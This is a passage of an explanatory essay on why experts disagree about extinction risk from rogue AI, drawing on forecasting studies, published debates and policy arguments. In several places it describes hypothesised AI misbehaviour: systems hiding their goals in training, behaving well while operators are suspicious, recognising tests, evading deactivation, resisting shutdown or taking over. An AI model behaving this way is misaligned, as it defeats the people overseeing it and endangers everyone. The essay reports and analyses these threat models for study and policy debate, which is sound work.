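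The audience was far from typical, since its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. The people who answered both surveys may also have been more impressed than those who didn't. If the other 91 or so hadn't changed their estimates, the average change for the whole room would have been about three points instead of six. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may have felt some pressure to report more worry after the talk. The study had no comparison group, and without a later survey, nobody knows how long the change lasted. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study.

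The survey shows that people who estimate the risk differently can still agree on priorities. Before the event, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher, so at least 36% supported the priority while giving a lower estimate.

### Looking for a bet with an opponent

In 2021, Yudkowsky had a series of long online conversations with Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, two other researchers who took rogue AI seriously. They published the transcripts with comments from colleagues. All three already knew the standard arguments, so they could concentrate on finding where they disagreed.

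Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed mainly about agents, meaning systems that make plans to achieve goals. Ngo thought AI might do very valuable work, such as alignment research, before it became a dangerous agent. Yudkowsky thought any system good enough at such work would already be dangerous, because it would have to be so good at finding effective plans.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Yudkowsky began by commenting live on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In a passage included in the published transcript, Christiano wrote that the main disagreement was about what would happen before superintelligent AI existed, rather than afterwards. He expected weaker systems to transform the economy first. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from modest effects to overwhelming power with little in between.

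The speed of AI progress matters because gradual progress would give people more warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who expected the AI revolution to be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

The historical evidence didn't resolve the disagreement. In a later transcript, Rob Bensinger, one of the commenters, asked why it mattered that most innovations have small effects. He argued that the physical world determines whether researchers could find an algorithm that reasons about science as well as people do without needing enormous computing power. Someone on Christiano's side could answer that the record of past innovations is some of the best evidence about whether such an algorithm exists.

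The participants sometimes disagreed about how to measure an advance that had already happened. One new system scored 2.7 times as high as the previous best on a set of Atari games. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought this was a big improvement but not an extraordinary one. Yudkowsky replied that the important question was how much more play the earlier system would have needed to catch up, a measure on which the same result could look like a leap rather than steady progress.

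Christiano wanted to turn the disagreement into bets, since people who expect different things before superintelligence should also make different predictions about the next few years. Yudkowsky thought the eventual outcome was much easier to predict than the events leading up to it, so his most confident claims were about a period when it would be too late to settle a bet.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which to compare forecasts, whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI achieved a gold-level result in July 2025, which favoured Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two. This is modest evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of AI progress in mathematics, but it doesn't show that progress is sudden, because fast, steady improvement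 could have produced the same result.

The search for a bet may also have made the exchange less persuasive. One reader noticed that Christiano had made few arguments for his position, because he was describing what each of them believed to find something they could bet on. Another commenter had tried to agree on a bet with Soares and had also failed.

### What opponents could both sign

Two influential accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, contributors to both published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on the website of the magazine Asterisk (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points of agreement, several of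 which concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

| Subject | What both sides signed | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will be a normal technology that spreads gradually | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within ten years | Its effects would not be normal | Whether it will arrive that soon |
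| Benchmarks | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether developers will probably fix this within ten years |
| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether far more powerful AI will soon follow |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI |
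| Critical systems | Current AI should not control them | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, with strong proof of safety |
| Transparency and audits | Developers should disclose safety measures and accept independent audits | Nothing listed |
| Government expertise | Governments should be able to track developments in AI | Nothing listed |
| Use across the economy | It is generally good | Nothing listed |
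| Rapid self-improvement in secret | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion in capability |

None of the eleven points gives a probability of catastrophe. Both sides agreed that people shouldn't give AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe if they turn out to be misaligned, but someone could support that rule whether they put the probability at 0.1% or 50%. The same is true of audits and government expertise, which are fairly cheap and useful against many dangers. The statement doesn't call for a halt to AI development, which would cost far more. A person's view of a halt would probably depend much more on how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

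Three of the authors attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run events could therefore do little to show which side was right.

The two groups' longer-term forecasts differed enormously. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years, because they thought strong AGI would require learning from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress.

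Both sides predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful. If mathematicians confirm the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026, AI will have come close to independent discovery more than two years before then, though people chose the problem and mathematics may not count as science. The mistake would be more awkward for the side that expected slower progress.

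The statement also did not change either side's underlying theory of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop that makes the other side's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains why middle ground is hard to find and argues that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

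Still, both sides agree that Kapoor and Narayanan's normal-technology thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Automating some research tasks wouldn't be enough, because both sides expect other parts of the research process to become bottlenecks. Research as a whole would have to speed up dramatically. Even then, the two sides could disagree about whether people could control the resulting systems.

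## Why rogue AI divides experts more than the other scenarios

The table shows how far apart two groups of forecasters were on each scenario. The ratio is the first group's median estimate divided by the second group's, so a ratio below 1 means the second group's estimate was higher.

| Scenario | Threshold | Date | Groups and medians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | Extinction that an AI intends | By 2100 | Concerned 12%, sceptics 0.02% | 600 |
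| Rogue AI or accident | Extinction that an AI causes unintentionally | By 2100 | Concerned 3%, sceptics 0.01% | 300 |
| Misuse | Extinction | By 2100 | Concerned 0.5%, sceptics 0.03% | 17 |
| Misuse | Average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale | By 2100 | Concerned 2%, sceptics 4% | 0.5 |
| Any AI cause | Extinction | By 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war, with or without AI | Extinction | By 2100 | Nuclear experts 0.55%, superforecasters 0.074% | 7.4 |
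| Rogue AI | Takeover that is an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | Carlsmith 5%, superforecasters 1% | 5 |
| Any AI cause | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | LEAP experts 62%, superforecasters 70% | 0.9 |
| AI-enabled pandemic | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, if AI matches top virologists | In 2028 | Biosecurity experts 1.5%, superforecasters similar | About 1 |
| Geopolitical destabilisation | Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies | Through 2040 | LEAP experts about two, superforecasters about two | 1 |

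The first four rows come from the 2023 adversarial collaboration and are the most useful, because the same two groups answered every question. The concerned group's median was 600 times the sceptics' for an AI that sets out to wipe out humanity, but only half the sceptics' for people using AI in ways that make life miserable. Rosenberg and colleagues found large gaps only on extinction, with the two medians within the same order of magnitude on every other outcome.

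However, the researchers had recruited people who disagreed about extinction from AI, which probably exaggerates the first two ratios. The 2022 tournament didn't select participants this way, and there the ratio for AI was barely higher than for nuclear war.

Individual estimates of pandemic risk can also differ by large ratios. In the survey on human-caused outbreaks in 2028, a quarter of forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, a factor of 200. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. Rogue AI stands out partly because the higher estimates reach double figures. People who give 0.005% and 1% for an outbreak next year can both treat it as unlikely, but AI estimates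 of 0.02% and 12% suggest very different plans for the century.

### How much of the spread comes from the question

Published estimates of an AI catastrophe by about 2030 range from 0.3% to more than 20%, but most of that range comes from asking about different events. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert also thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance by 2031 of

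62% × 25% ≈ 15%

The Delphi panel's estimates for rogue AI, weapons, racing and the other closest risks were between about 17% and 22% by September 2030, with the same $100 billion threshold for financial losses. The two panels therefore roughly agree when the harm is similar, with estimates that differ by a factor of less than 1.5. But LEAP's experts gave only a 0.3% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, or 1% if they assumed rapid progress. Their estimates differed by a factor of about 50 depending on which event they were asked about.

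The match is loose, because the two studies set different thresholds for deaths and the Delphi panellists rated each risk separately.

Estimates for the whole century also look closer together when they use the same threshold. The median chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12% among the AI experts in 2022, 5% among LEAP's experts in 2026 and 2.13% among the superforecasters in 2022. None of these groups was selected for its views on AI, and the highest median is less than six times the lowest.

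The 2023 groups gave estimates for the same outcomes and deadlines, so differences in wording can't explain the gap between them. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction without anyone wanting it differed by factors of 600 and 300.

Part of their disagreement was about timing. The survey also asked when one of a set of bad outcomes, from very low well-being to extinction, would happen:

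| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The sceptics are the more worried group about the period after 2100, but they may mostly expect disasters short of human extinction. Such disasters made up most of the probability they gave to catastrophe before 2100.

### Slow change or a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that arguments about AI often turned into arguments about how the world works. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from what humans did to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary to claim that AI would end a species that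 has survived for hundreds of thousands of years or that this species would survive alongside something smarter.

An estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on the choice of comparison. Suppose a less intelligent species has a 50% chance of dying out when a more intelligent one arrives, and an ordinary new technology has a 0.01% chance of wiping out its inventors. A forecaster who thinks AI has a 40% chance of resembling a new species, and otherwise resembles an ordinary technology, gets an overall risk of about 20%. A forecaster who agrees about everything else but gives the species comparison a 0.22% chance gets about 0.12%. These two estimates match the final medians of the two groups in 2023.

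On these assumptions, a very low estimate requires near certainty that the species comparison is wrong. One concerned participant similarly argued that having several plausible comparisons should cast doubt on extremely confident starting points. A sceptic can answer that the 50% is a guess. Humans competed with mammoths as hunters who had evolved to survive, while people design AI systems and can choose not to use them.

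This explanation fits most of the table. Epidemics, industrial accidents and dictatorships happen even in a world that changes slowly, so someone who expects slow change can still give them high probabilities, as the superforecasters did for an event with 50 deaths. Rogue AI would break with all past experience. The explanation fits nuclear extinction less well, because a nuclear war could be over in hours and wouldn't need any new technology, yet experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of seven.

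Sceptics who expect slow change can also expect powerful AI. In 2023, both the sceptics and the concerned group gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Some sceptics cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. But one sceptic, under the pseudonym Flint, gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI-controlled robot could follow instructions to assemble a complicated model car. Yael, from the concerned group, gave a 33% chance. Flint put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not a robot could do this by 2030.

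The sceptics mostly expected a delay between capable AI and powerful AI. They thought businesses and governments would be slow to adopt AI, and that useful training data might run out. Their median estimate of the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. This could explain a modest part of the gap. If everything else is equal, a 20% chance that the technology won't be widely used lowers a risk estimate by only about a fifth.

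### Arguments that nobody can test yet

The two groups also gave different weight to theory. Blake, one of the sceptics, thought that theories about complex events usually fail in practice unless they have a solid basis such as mathematics. Others objected to forecasts based on thought experiments, or said that a story about how a catastrophe could happen doesn't show how likely it is.

Experts and superforecasters gave the same tiny estimate for human extinction from natural events such as asteroid impacts, even though an asteroid wiping out humanity would be as unprecedented as rogue AI doing so. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can estimate how often large ones occur from the relationship between size and frequency. Sceptics are therefore willing to forecast an unprecedented event from a theory that people have tested on smaller examples, but the argument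 for rogue AI has had much less testing of that kind.

Concerned participants replied that past frequencies can't settle the matter for an unprecedented technology. One denied that the argument was long or convoluted. In that participant's view, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

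Much of the untested theory concerns what goals an AI would have. In misuse scenarios, a person supplies the intention, and nobody doubts that some people want to kill, but a rogue AI's dangerous goal has to come from training. Sceptics argued that an AI could have a very wide range of goals, few of which require the end of humanity. Blake compared this to how people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Other sceptics argued that violence and deception have drawbacks, including the risk of retaliation, and that AI trained on human data would probably learn human values.

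The concerned group answered that an AI could harm people without hating them, if it needed the energy, land and materials they use or treated them as a threat to its plans. Giving a system a modest goal might not help, because more resources and security would still make success more likely. A system could also behave well in training and then pursue a different goal in situations its developers never tested.

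The 2023 figures allow a rough test of how much the dispute about AI's goals matters. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of 600 for extinction that an AI intends and by a factor of 17 for misuse. If the groups disagreed equally about everything else in the two scenarios, the dispute about goals would have to account for the remaining factor of about 35. However, a sceptic called Gus gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and thought a few other sceptics would find even that too high. A estimate of 100% would be less than seven times Gus's. Unless other sceptics gave much lower figures, the groups must also have disagreed about whether such an AI would exist in time and whether it could succeed.

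Distrust of theory helps explain why the sceptics' estimates started so low, but it explains less well why they expected demonstrations to change those estimates so little. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had recently gained some empirical support after being purely theoretical, including early signs of deception and cheating. But the sceptics of 2023 expected to raise their median only from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation, while the concerned group would still be at 25%.

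### Killing everyone and stopping a disaster

The sceptics' argument that killing everyone would be very hard helps explain why their estimates for extinction are so low. It does little to explain why experts disagree more about rogue AI than about misuse, because a terrorist would face the same difficulty. It could explain this only if the concerned group thought rogue AI would be far better at killing everyone than any person using AI.

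The question about 60% of humanity dying is a more direct test, because the AI would not have to find the last survivors. On this question, the ratio between the groups' estimates fell by a factor of about five, to 32, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about more than whether a small number of people would survive. Riley, a concerned participant, argued that the distinction between killing 60% of people and killing everyone hardly matters, because a system willing to kill that many probably wouldn't make an effort to spare the rest.

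People's response to danger seems to matter more. Sceptics expected harmful behaviour to alarm people, who would then shut systems down or restrict them. That argument applies to every scenario, but a rogue AI could plan around the response. Unlike a virus under quarantine, an intelligent system might detect that its operators were becoming suspicious and behave better until they relaxed.

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument provide the best evidence that the dispute depends on this response. They nearly agreed with him on the chance of $1 trillion of damage, but his estimate of the chance that such damage would lead to existential catastrophe was 19 times theirs, partly because they doubted that a takeover would be that bad.

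The concerned participants also disagreed among themselves about how people would respond to AI disasters. If AI caused two large disasters within three years, one participant would put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and another at 6%. The first might have taken the disasters as proof that people couldn't control AI, and the second might have expected them to frighten governments into acting.

Experts also disagree about whether AI systems would restrain one another. One participant suggested that if progress is gradual, many systems of similar ability will exist at once, and those with a stake in the existing order might stop any one of them from taking over. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an argument for the opposite outcome. Because software can be copied at almost no cost and run on all available hardware, a small advantage could compound until one system dominates the others. There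 is no comparable dispute about pandemics, because no one expects one pathogen to stop another from spreading.

### Trust, careers and loyalty

The 2023 groups had little faith in each other's judgement. The study scored how informative each question was to participants, as a percentage of the maximum. The question of whether well-known alignment researchers had become much less worried scored 2.43% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. The question of whether superforecasters had become more worried scored 1.15% for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant.

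This mistrust can't have caused the initial gap, since people had to disagree before they had reason to doubt one another. But it helps explain why eight weeks of discussion changed so little. A forecaster who thinks their opponents reason badly learns almost nothing from the fact that those opponents are worried. In biology, experts and superforecasters could trust a laboratory result without trusting each other, but many of the proposed tests for rogue AI depend on somebody's judgement about what a system was trying to do.

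Experts' views may also reflect who chooses to enter a field. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who reinforce that belief. A reader of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared surveys of AI researchers to surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but that is poor evidence of what philosophers in general believe, since believers are more likely to choose the subject.

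Selection of this kind should affect other fields too. People may study pandemics because pandemics frighten them, and the Delphi panel's specialists in rogue AI, misuse and concentrated power all gave similar estimates for the risk they worked on. In the 2022 tournament, nuclear experts' estimates exceeded the superforecasters' by as large a ratio as AI experts' estimates did. So selection into a field could plausibly produce a sevenfold or eightfold gap on almost any extinction risk. A 600-fold gap on rogue AI would require much stronger selection, which is possible for the 2023 groups because the researchers deliberately chose people from the two extremes.

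Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. They give no measurements to support this, and loyalty could affect sceptics' estimates too. A researcher who has publicly called the danger science fiction would find it embarrassing to announce a 10% estimate. For financial reasons, an AI company might play down a risk to avoid regulation or emphasise it to make its products seem powerful.

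The 2023 participants' behaviour gives only limited support to the idea that they were defending a team. Eleven of the 22 moved at least slightly towards the other side. Several sceptics also objected to the label, including Gus, who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But participants appear only under aliases in the published results, so changing their minds carried little risk to their public reputations. The project therefore provides little evidence about how loyalty affects people who post estimates under their own names.

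### Why shared evidence may leave people apart

Aumann's agreement theorem suggests that two perfectly rational people who start from the same prior should not keep disagreeing once they share their estimates. Suppose one announces 20% and the other 0.12%. Each should conclude that the other has seen strong evidence, revise their own figure and announce the new one, repeating this until the figures match. Later researchers extended the result to many other settings, and *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) remarks that rational people who talk to one another seem able to keep disagreeing only in a pathological model.

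The theorem depends on a shared prior, which the 2023 groups don't seem to have had. Rosenberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why the groups' estimates moved so little. Comments on a forum also gave participants little new evidence about what AI would do.

New evidence wouldn't necessarily bring them together either, even if they interpreted it in exactly the same way. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. They then learn something that both consider ten times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten. The sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the concerned person's go from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76. More evidence of the same strength would have these effects:

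| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |

The concerned person's odds are 333 times the sceptic's in every row. But the gap between their probabilities widens before it narrows, and it takes four independent pieces of alarming evidence to bring them within ten percentage points of each other.

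Reassuring evidence of the same strength would narrow the gap faster. One piece would reduce the concerned person's estimate from 25% to 3.2% and the sceptic's from 0.1% to 0.01%, leaving them about three points apart. This is why years without dangerous behaviour could narrow the disagreement more than a frightening demonstration would. Most of the convergence expected from the best question in the 2023 project likewise came from the concerned group lowering its estimates if evaluators found nothing.

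All of this assumes that both people agree on what the evidence means. In the standard model, two people with different priors watch the same endless series of signals, and each is certain how often every signal would appear if a given hypothesis were true. Their beliefs eventually converge. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that even a vanishingly small doubt about those frequencies can leave large and permanent differences between their beliefs.

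*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook treatment, explains the result with an example that has two hypotheses and two signals. In an AI version of the example, the sceptic and the concerned person watch an unlimited number of safety tests. Both expect AI systems to misbehave in about 70% of tests if the risk is real and in about 30% if it isn't. But each also sees a 1% chance that the tests are a bad guide, in which case any rate of misbehaviour is equally likely whether or not the risk is real.

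If the rate turns out to be 50%, it matches neither prediction. Both people then conclude that the tests are a bad guide to the risk and return to their original estimates of 0.1% and 25%, even after seeing infinite evidence.

Even a rate of 70% doesn't produce agreement. In the standard model it would prove that the risk is real. Here, a small possibility always remains that the tests are misleading, so the evidence multiplies each person's odds by a finite number. If "about 70%" means anywhere from 65% to 75%, and "about 30%" means 25% to 35%, the multiplier is

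(0.99 ÷ 0.1 + 0.01) ÷ 0.01 = 991

The top line is the probability density of a 70% rate if the risk is real, and the bottom line is the density if it isn't. The concerned person ends up with a 99.7% probability that the risk is real, and the sceptic with about 50%. Further tests can't change either estimate, because both people already know the long-run rate exactly.

Real safety tests leave room for this kind of doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from 100 experts, says that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently from how they would in real use. If a dangerous system would behave as well in tests as a safe one, good behaviour in tests should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. The report also cautions that the risk may still be high when testers find no problem.

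Rogue AI divides experts more than pandemics do partly because people disagree more about what many AI developments would mean. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all expected to become more worried if AI helped more novices make a virus. But the 2023 participants split almost evenly on whether an AI-driven economic boom would make catastrophe more or less likely. Nearly all of them did agree that an AI able to replicate and evade deactivation would be a bad sign. Some evidence about rogue AI could therefore move experts' views in the same direction, as in biology, provided that the tests are hard for a system to recognise.

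### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Governments may have to act before experts agree. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes scenarios in which AI systems evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are.

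Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should ignore probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI. They list three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. The second is to use a tested physical model, as astronomers do, but no such model exists for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which a doubter has no reason to accept without a relevant track record. They say the written explanations from the 2022 tournament contain the same kind of speculation anyone might offer.

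The blogger titotal makes a similar point about past data in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers can use the variation in death tolls from past terrorist attacks to estimate the chance of a much larger one. The same method applied to deaths from AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

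Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record can show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Their answers differ only for very rare events, and then only slightly, so the difference in their average scores is tiny compared with the effect of luck. If the two forecast separate sets of events with a full range of probabilities, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better one with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with a Brier score.

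The problem is smaller if both people forecast the same rare events, because luck then affects them almost equally. By a rough calculation, about a thousand events with true probabilities below 1% would be enough to tell the two forecasters apart using the logarithmic score. Around five of those events would happen, while the cautious forecaster would have predicted ten. Researchers could run such a test with questions about unusual accidents or political upsets, but it wouldn't show that skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting human extinction.

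Their last objection is that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom without a justification they can examine, and a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide one. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which would place real burdens on companies and researchers because of a speculative danger. They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15%.

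Molly Hickman, a researcher on the 2023 collaboration, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe some policies as helpful even if the risk is "negligible", which readers could take to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. A number makes the claim precise enough to criticise.

Her own example shows this, though unintentionally. She imagines one person who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%, and both agree that a huge AI-enabled cyberattack would worry them more. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated estimate. Nobody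 could have found this mistake if the person had said only "almost impossible" and "still very unlikely".

Hickman also points to the war in Ukraine. While commentators were publishing contradictory predictions, forecasters on the platform Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts helped people follow a confusing situation, but the example doesn't answer the main objection, because invasions have happened many times and this question had an answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of nearer and more ordinary events, such as AI's effects on jobs.

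Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. A reader of their essay gave a better reply, arguing that if nobody knows the probability, governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. Rejecting a restriction because the danger is too speculative has the same practical effect as treating the probability as low.

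Rough probabilities can at least show which decisions depend on the dispute. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and a government is willing to spend $1 million to prevent each death. A $10 billion safety programme that cut the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above

$10 billion ÷ (10% × 800 million × $1 million) = 0.0125%

A halt to AI development that cost $50 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 12.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% should therefore both support the programme, but they would disagree about the halt. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds, using a formal model of social welfare, that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety. In some versions of the model, a planner who can't remove the risk entirely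 would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of reasoning as a trap, because when the possible loss is so large, almost any invented probability justifies almost any expense. They compare it to Pascal's wager, in which the tiniest chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The calculation above has the same weakness, since the safety programme passes at 0.0125% and no forecaster has a track record of telling 0.0125% from a tenth of that.

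Other researchers are trying to replace intuition with models that people can check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits a risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at every stage and the damage done. Experts then estimate how a given score on an AI test would change each part. If two experts disagree about the total, they can see which parts they estimated differently, and if the model predicts a tenfold increase in damage that doesn't appear, they can find out why. So far the team has tested the method mostly on cyberattacks, where AI already increases the danger. The method is also meant to cover loss of control, but experts would then have to estimate steps that have never happened.

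AI companies already depend on these judgements when they decide how much risk is acceptable in each model they release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way for anyone to validate those decisions beforehand.
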